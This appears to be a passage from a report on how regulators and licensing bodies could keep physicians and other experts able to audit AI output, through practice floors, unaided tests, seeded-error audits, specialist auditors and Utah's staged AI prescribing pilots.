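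Testing a program at several hospitals would quickly reveal some problems that individual review can't catch. Price describes a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers had trained it, but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

Random audits also put expert time to better use. Experts could spend half an hour on each of 300 randomly chosen outputs, which no hospital could do for every patient. If they found no errors, they could be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But an audit doesn't protect patients outside the sample, and it can miss problems in small groups. If a system fails half of the time for a group that makes up 1 patient in 200, a sample of 300 would contain only one or two of those patients and have roughly an even chance of including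 no failures.

The proposal still needs experts who can recognise the errors of a system that may be better than they are. This should be easier for auditors than for reviewers, because auditors would have more time and could wait for biopsies or other outcomes. But if hospitals no longer needed clinicians to practise the task, it isn't clear where the next generation of auditors would come from.

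Regulators often don't know how well an AI system performs without a specialist, and they would at least learn this from testing it alone. Requiring a comparison of its results with and without a physician's review before mandating a signature would be easier to defend than the present rules or a general move to autonomous AI.

### Why keep a named person?

Naming a responsible person is worthwhile even when that person catches few errors. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened and answer a complaint. If nobody has signed, the hospital can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the hospital for not following the instructions. A licensing body can also discipline a physician but not a program.

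A signature also gives the professional some power over the employer. A radiologist whose licence is at stake has a reason to refuse to approve 200 scans in an hour, and can cite a professional duty. An employee who only operates the software would find it harder to object. Refusing works only if the employer can't easily find a more compliant radiologist, so it depends on the professional body enforcing its rules against everyone.

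Responsibility may not make people more careful. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect in the cockpit experiments, and a rule that assigns responsibility may have as little effect on a physician who has signed thousands of reports without a problem.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the checks they can make. The physician who signs a discharge letter could be responsible for checking that the plan suits the patient and matches the record. The hospital could be responsible for giving the physician enough time and for monitoring the software's results, and the developer for faults that only its own tests could have revealed. The rules for lawyers are already close to this for citations, since any lawyer can look up a case. For a diagnosis by a system that outperforms the physician, regulators would first have to find out which of its errors the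 physician can catch.

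## How could licensing bodies keep experts able to audit?

A professional licence mainly shows that its holder was competent when they earned it. Some licences also become inactive if the holder stops doing the work. Nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots, who spend much of their working time watching automated systems, hold licences of this kind. Their regulators set a practice floor, which is the minimum amount of recent hands-on work a holder must show to keep the licence active.

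### Reactor operators and airline pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* requires an operator at a US nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. The operator must fill a post that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague doesn't count. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction before resuming, including a complete plant tour and shift handovers.

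Quiet shifts count as much as eventful ones, so working the hours doesn't prove that an operator could handle an emergency. Operators must therefore also pass an operating test every year and a written examination about every two years. In the standard training programme, they practise a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and a fault in an automatic control system every two years. They can practise most of this on a simulator.

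Airline pilots have a simpler minimum standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who hasn't must make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require further manoeuvres first.

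The rule doesn't mention flying by hand, so a pilot could probably meet it with a few minutes of manual control. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, issued a non-binding alert to encourage more manual flying. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights.

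Three years later the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that automation did 90% of the flying, but nobody had checked this across the industry. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

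The auditors also examined how airlines taught pilots to monitor automation, a task closer to checking an AI's output than flying by hand is. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening for the announcements pilots make to each other. The inspector general recommended measurable standards, but the FAA agreed only to define pilots' monitoring duties and rejected metrics as the basis for training.

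These findings are ten years old. A rule that airlines had to follow by 2019 added training and tests in manually flown departures and arrivals. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the FAA repeated its advice on hand-flying that year. The FAA also covered the subject in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which again consists of guidance and recommended practices.

### Medicine, law and accountancy

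Federal rules have also long required American radiologists who read mammograms to read at least 960 in every 24 months. Those who fall short must read up to 240 under supervision before they work alone again. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist who reads the minimum will see about five cancers in two years. Mammograms that software marked first count toward the minimum, so a radiologist could meet it without reading any unaided.

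| | Recent work | Return after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 supervised hours |
| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Three more under a check pilot, who must certify proficiency |
| US mammography reader | 960 mammograms in 24 months | Up to 240 supervised mammograms |

Some physicians also take regular tests. Radiologists in England's lung-screening programme read a set of selected scans every year. American internists can keep their board certification by answering up to 30 questions a quarter, and they may look things up. Looking things up resembles ordinary practice, but a test that allows it doesn't measure what a physician would notice without help.

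Lawyers and accountants in most US states keep their licences partly by completing set hours of continuing education. They don't normally retake the examination they passed to enter the profession. Attending a course, even one about AI, is weak evidence that an expert can check AI advice.

Trainees often face firmer minimums. American surgical residents, for example, must log set numbers of operations before they qualify. Licensing bodies could similarly require trainees to diagnose a minimum number of cases before seeing any automated advice.

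### Practice floors and unaided tests

Gan and Gan suggest adapting all three parts of the reactor rules to people who check automated output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that reviewers need to catch rather than a round number of hours.

Licensing bodies could require physicians to make a minimum number of unaided diagnoses, say 100 every quarter. Physicians could record their own diagnosis, then look at the software's before treating the patient, so no patient would lose the software's help. At an extra four minutes per case, this would take each physician less than seven hours a quarter. But physicians who answer first may cling to a wrong answer, so hospitals should check whether the practice harms their final decisions.

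Employers may not pay for enough practice unless somebody requires it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an employer that uses the intermediate checker and bears the full cost of errors keeps its reviewers skilled enough to catch 50% of errors when the checker first fails. If the employer bears only 30% of the cost, its reviewers catch 23%. Requiring every employer to maintain the 50% level adds no cost for those that bear the full cost of errors and use either of the two weaker checkers, because they already reach it. With the strongest checker, the requirement adds about 15% to the employer's combined cost of errors, practice and training.

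The evidence is mixed on whether requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice would work. Airline pilots who had practiced more recently flew better by hand, but the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did enough colonoscopies without AI to meet most such requirements.

Unaided tests would reveal such a decline if they contained enough cases and resembled the situation that the regulator is worried about. One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the inspector general's auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes during the test. The auditors also cite a NASA study suggesting that pilots who practise abnormal events under predictable conditions may not respond as well in a real flight. Similarly, a physician who knows that every tenth test case contains a wrong dose may do better on the test than in ordinary practice.

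A test of 200 cases at five minutes each also takes almost 17 hours, and shortening it would cause more reviewers to pass or fail wrongly. Suppose reviewers must catch at least half of 40 seeded errors to pass. A reviewer who would catch 60% of such errors in the long run has about a 7% chance of failing, and one who would catch only 40% has about a 13% chance of passing. Losing a licence over one bad result would be harsh, so a failure should probably lead to more testing or supervised practice.

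### How much skill should reviewers hold in reserve?

If a hospital's software fails, its physicians must treat patients with the skill they already have until any promised retraining takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the physicians need at the start of such a failure.

Suppose a hospital needs a skill level of 1, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to count. The existing skill must then cover today's decisions and those of the next three periods. A hospital that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it must start with

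1 / 0.9³ = 1.372,

or about 37% more than it needs on the first day. More generally, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to count, the starting stock must be 1/*q*^(*L* − 1) times the requirement.

| Skill lost per period | Training counts after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
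| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

Skill here is the squared sensitivity index above that of untrained people, so 37% more skill doesn't mean catching 37% more errors. Suppose reviewers must catch at least half of the errors throughout the wait while wrongly rejecting 5% of correct outputs. In Gan and Gan's model, they would need to catch about 60% at the start. If they started at 50%, they would catch only about 41% by the last period before the training counted. A licensing body that wants to guarantee 50% should therefore set the pass mark for the unaided test near 60%.

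The 10% loss and the four-period delay are illustrative, and a period could be a month or a year. The reserve can be smaller if reviewers regain skill by working without the software, or if trainees are about to qualify. In the example, adding 0.1 of skill each period would replace what reviewers lose, so a starting stock of 1 would be enough.

A hospital can also tell reviewers to reject more outputs during a breakdown. In the simulation, reviewers at the employer with the strongest checker catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker fails. If they are allowed to wrongly reject 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, they catch 50.6%. The hospital then has four times as many false alarms to handle, which is feasible only if the extra patients can wait or someone else can see them.

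The reserve soon becomes unrealistic for experts who take years to train. If skill fades by 20% a year and a replacement takes eight years to train, the hospital would need almost five times the required skill. Keeping its present experts in practice would be much cheaper.

### Seeded-error audits and supervised return

Seeding errors into routine work measures how reviewers perform on an ordinary day, without the preparation they would do for a scheduled test. A licensing body could keep a bank of verified cases, supply them to hospitals and require the hospitals to report the results. It would need to enforce this requirement, since some US airports failed to report the results of their fake-threat tests. The hospital's software must also withdraw each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone treats a patient based on it.

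These audits measure departments more precisely than individuals. Suppose a hospital gives each of 20 reviewers one seeded error a week. In a year it will have 1,040 results, enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about 3 percentage points. The estimate for each reviewer would rest on only 52 results and could be off by about 14 points. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger because some errors are harder to spot than others. If the department catches too few errors, the cause may be the workload or the display, which retraining individuals would not fix.

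Reviewers who fall below a floor or repeatedly fail a test need a way to requalify. The reactor rule requires the same 40 hours whether an operator missed one quarter or was away much longer, although the operator must also be up to date with the tests. The pilot rule seems a better model for reviewers, because the check pilot must certify proficiency and can ask for more practice. A physician returning to unaided diagnosis could similarly work with a colleague until the physician had judged enough difficult cases correctly.

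Supervision takes time from colleagues who have kept their skills. If ten physicians each need 40 supervised hours, the hospital has to find 400 hours of competent colleagues' time. Supervision also fails if everybody has relied on the software and lost the same skill. A licensing body might therefore need to ensure that some supervisors keep practicing the skill, even in hospitals where the software rarely fails.

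### Protected cases and specialist auditors

Practice floors preserve skills that people already have, so they do little for trainees who have always worked with AI. A training programme could have trainees work through some cases alone before they see any automated advice. According to the inspector general's report, Airbus's training plan for the A350 similarly devoted the first simulator session to manual flying, so that pilots learned to control the aircraft before they used the automation.

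The experiment with programmers learning a new library partly supports this approach. But those who asked the AI for explanations also did well, so trainees can probably use AI as long as they also make their own attempt and find out why it was wrong.

Protected cases slow down the work, and an experienced colleague has to discuss them with the trainee. They may also include too few of the problems that trainees most need to see. If a hospital reserved 2,000 screening mammograms a year for ten trainees, each would read 200, with about one cancer among them. The programme would have to add past cases with known answers, including some where the software was wrong.

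A licensing body could create a separate licence for full-time auditors rather than keep every professional able to audit. These specialists would do enough unaided work to keep their skill and carry out random audits like those Price proposes. In accountancy, the US audit regulator's inspectors already re-examine selected audits by the firms it oversees. If an auditor needs half an hour per output, a sample of 300 outputs from one system takes 150 hours, so one person with 1,500 hours a year could examine ten systems.

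Overall staff numbers could hide a shortage of experts who are able to audit. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so the average number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A health service with thousands of licensed physicians could similarly have far too few who can audit a particular diagnostic system.

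If hospitals stopped teaching ordinary physicians to diagnose without AI, auditors would need their own training programme. Training a few hundred people might be affordable, but the organisers would have to choose candidates who had not yet shown any talent for the work.

### Licensing the system instead

Regulators could also put the software through something like a licensing process and reduce human review as it proves reliable. Utah is trying this with an app that prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company, Nolla Health, relief from certain rules for 12 months. The agreement, which the state's Division of Professional Licensing also joined, explicitly doesn't endorse the software, and Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the software's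 output causes.

Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app can prescribe only topical treatments, and only for mild to moderate acne. It examines pictures of the patient's face and asks about their medical history. The company described the pilot's three stages in a post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

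| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. This resembles a young doctor's progress from close supervision to independent practice.

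Utah had already started a pilot in which software from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by Sunil, said that with this programme the state was "giving something that is not human a medical license". Bressman and other experts want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but don't necessarily oppose it.

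The comparison with a doctor's licence has limits. A doctor's abilities usually change slowly, but an update can change how software treats every patient overnight. A regulator should therefore treat a substantially changed model as a new applicant. Software also repeats the same flaw in the same circumstances, so one undetected error can affect many more patients than one doctor's bad habit, but a developer can correct that error everywhere at once.

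### How much does a clean record prove?

The target of 95% agreement is fairly demanding for 100 patients. Software that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of reaching it. At 93%, the chance is about 29%.

But agreement doesn't prove that the prescriptions are right, because the physicians are approving what the software has already written. If they notice only half of the wrong prescriptions and never object to a right one, 95% agreement means about 10% of all the prescriptions are wrong. Nolla could find out what share of errors they notice by planting some wrong prescriptions among the first 100 and withdrawing them before they reached a patient. It could also ask the physicians to choose a treatment before seeing the software's choice.

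Meeting the target of no serious adverse events would be limited evidence that the software is safe. If it seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients came to serious harm. Finding no serious harm among 500 patients is good evidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

The sample in the third stage has the same problem. If a share *p* of prescriptions contain a harmful error, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of including at least one, *n* has to be about 3/*p*.

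| Prescriptions with a harmful error | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of including one | Prescriptions issued by then, with a 10% sample | Reviews needed if physicians recognise half of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 |

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the software would have issued about 30 harmful prescriptions by the time physicians could be 95% confident that their sample included one. They might find one much sooner, but a single error might look like bad luck rather than part of a pattern.

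Reviewing every escalation and side effect helps with harms that patients notice and report. The random sample is more useful for harms they don't notice, such as a prescription that delays treatment of another condition. For these, Nolla could choose cases by risk. Suppose all the harmful errors occurred among the 5% of patients who were taking a certain other medicine. Reviewing all of those patients' cases would take half as much work as the 10% sample and cover every error instead of a tenth. But somebody has to suspect the medicine first, so a random sample is still necessary to find errors nobody expected.

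Random reviews may also become less effective as the software improves, because of the low-prevalence effect. Seeded errors would therefore be more useful in the third stage than in the first, when the physicians are probably still suspicious of it.

Acne is a sensible place to begin because a wrong cream is seldom dangerous and the patient can stop using it, but the same schedule would be much weaker evidence for drugs that can kill. Doctronic's programme covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead says they review the first 250 renewals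 in each drug class beforehand, then a random sample of about 10%.

If a regulator checks 250 renewals in one class and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that the error rate for that class is below about 1.2%. If the 250 are spread across all classes, a class that accounts for 2% of renewals contributes only about five. Software that got a quarter of that class wrong would still have a 24% chance of getting all five right.

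### Boards that don't control the workplace

A licensing body can tell a physician to practise without AI, but the hospital decides whether the software is on and how long each appointment lasts. Nuclear and aviation regulators have more control because they also regulate the employer. The US nuclear regulator licenses both the plant and its operators, and requires the plant to run an approved training programme. The pilot rule likewise bars pilots without recent experience from flying and airlines from using them.

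State medical boards license physicians, not hospitals, so requiring only physicians to do a minimum amount of unaided practice could punish them for their employer's choices. The boards could let physicians meet the requirement by reviewing past cases on a separate website, but many would then have to practise in their own time. Regulators or insurers with power over hospitals could require hospitals to pay physicians for that time. In Europe, hospitals that use high-risk AI will have to assign oversight to competent people, and regulators could ask for recent unaided test results as proof of competence.

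Having power over employers isn't enough if a regulator only advises them. The FAA encouraged manual flying but didn't measure it, though it could have required airlines to record it.

### Counting hours when skill is what matters

A regulator can easily count shifts, scans or hours, but people can meet such a quota without practising anything difficult. A physician who has to make 100 unaided diagnoses might choose the 100 easiest patients. Selecting the patients at random would prevent this, and software could record whether the physician gave an answer before seeing the AI's.

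Self-reported practice is even less reliable. The inspector general's report describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they had to fly with only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, depending on the manoeuvre, below the 4 that corresponded to the FAA's standard.

These problems are a good reason to combine floors with tests, as the reactor rules do. A regulator could also relax the floor for people who keep passing. If a physician catches enough errors after only 50 unaided cases a quarter, the regulator has little reason to insist on 100. If many physicians complete 100 cases and still fail, the regulator has probably chosen the wrong kind of practice.

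### When no expert can judge the output

Practice can restore a lost skill, but it can't teach a physician to see a cancer that no human can see. Once no expert can catch a system's remaining errors, requiring a minimum amount of practice at checking for them wastes time. It may also do harm if it leads patients and courts to believe that an expert's sign-off still protects anyone.

A licensing body could look for this point by testing its most practised experts on errors that biopsies or other outcomes have revealed. If these experts catch errors that ordinary reviewers miss, more practice might help those reviewers. If the experts miss them too, even with plenty of time and the software switched off, the licensing body should rely on outcome comparisons or mechanical checks for that kind of error.

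Experts could still need unaided skill as a backup. A physician who can't improve on a working system may be the only person able to treat a stroke patient when it breaks down. The licensing body would then have to test whether the physician can do the work safely alone, and a poor score for catching the system's errors would not be a reason to withhold the licence.
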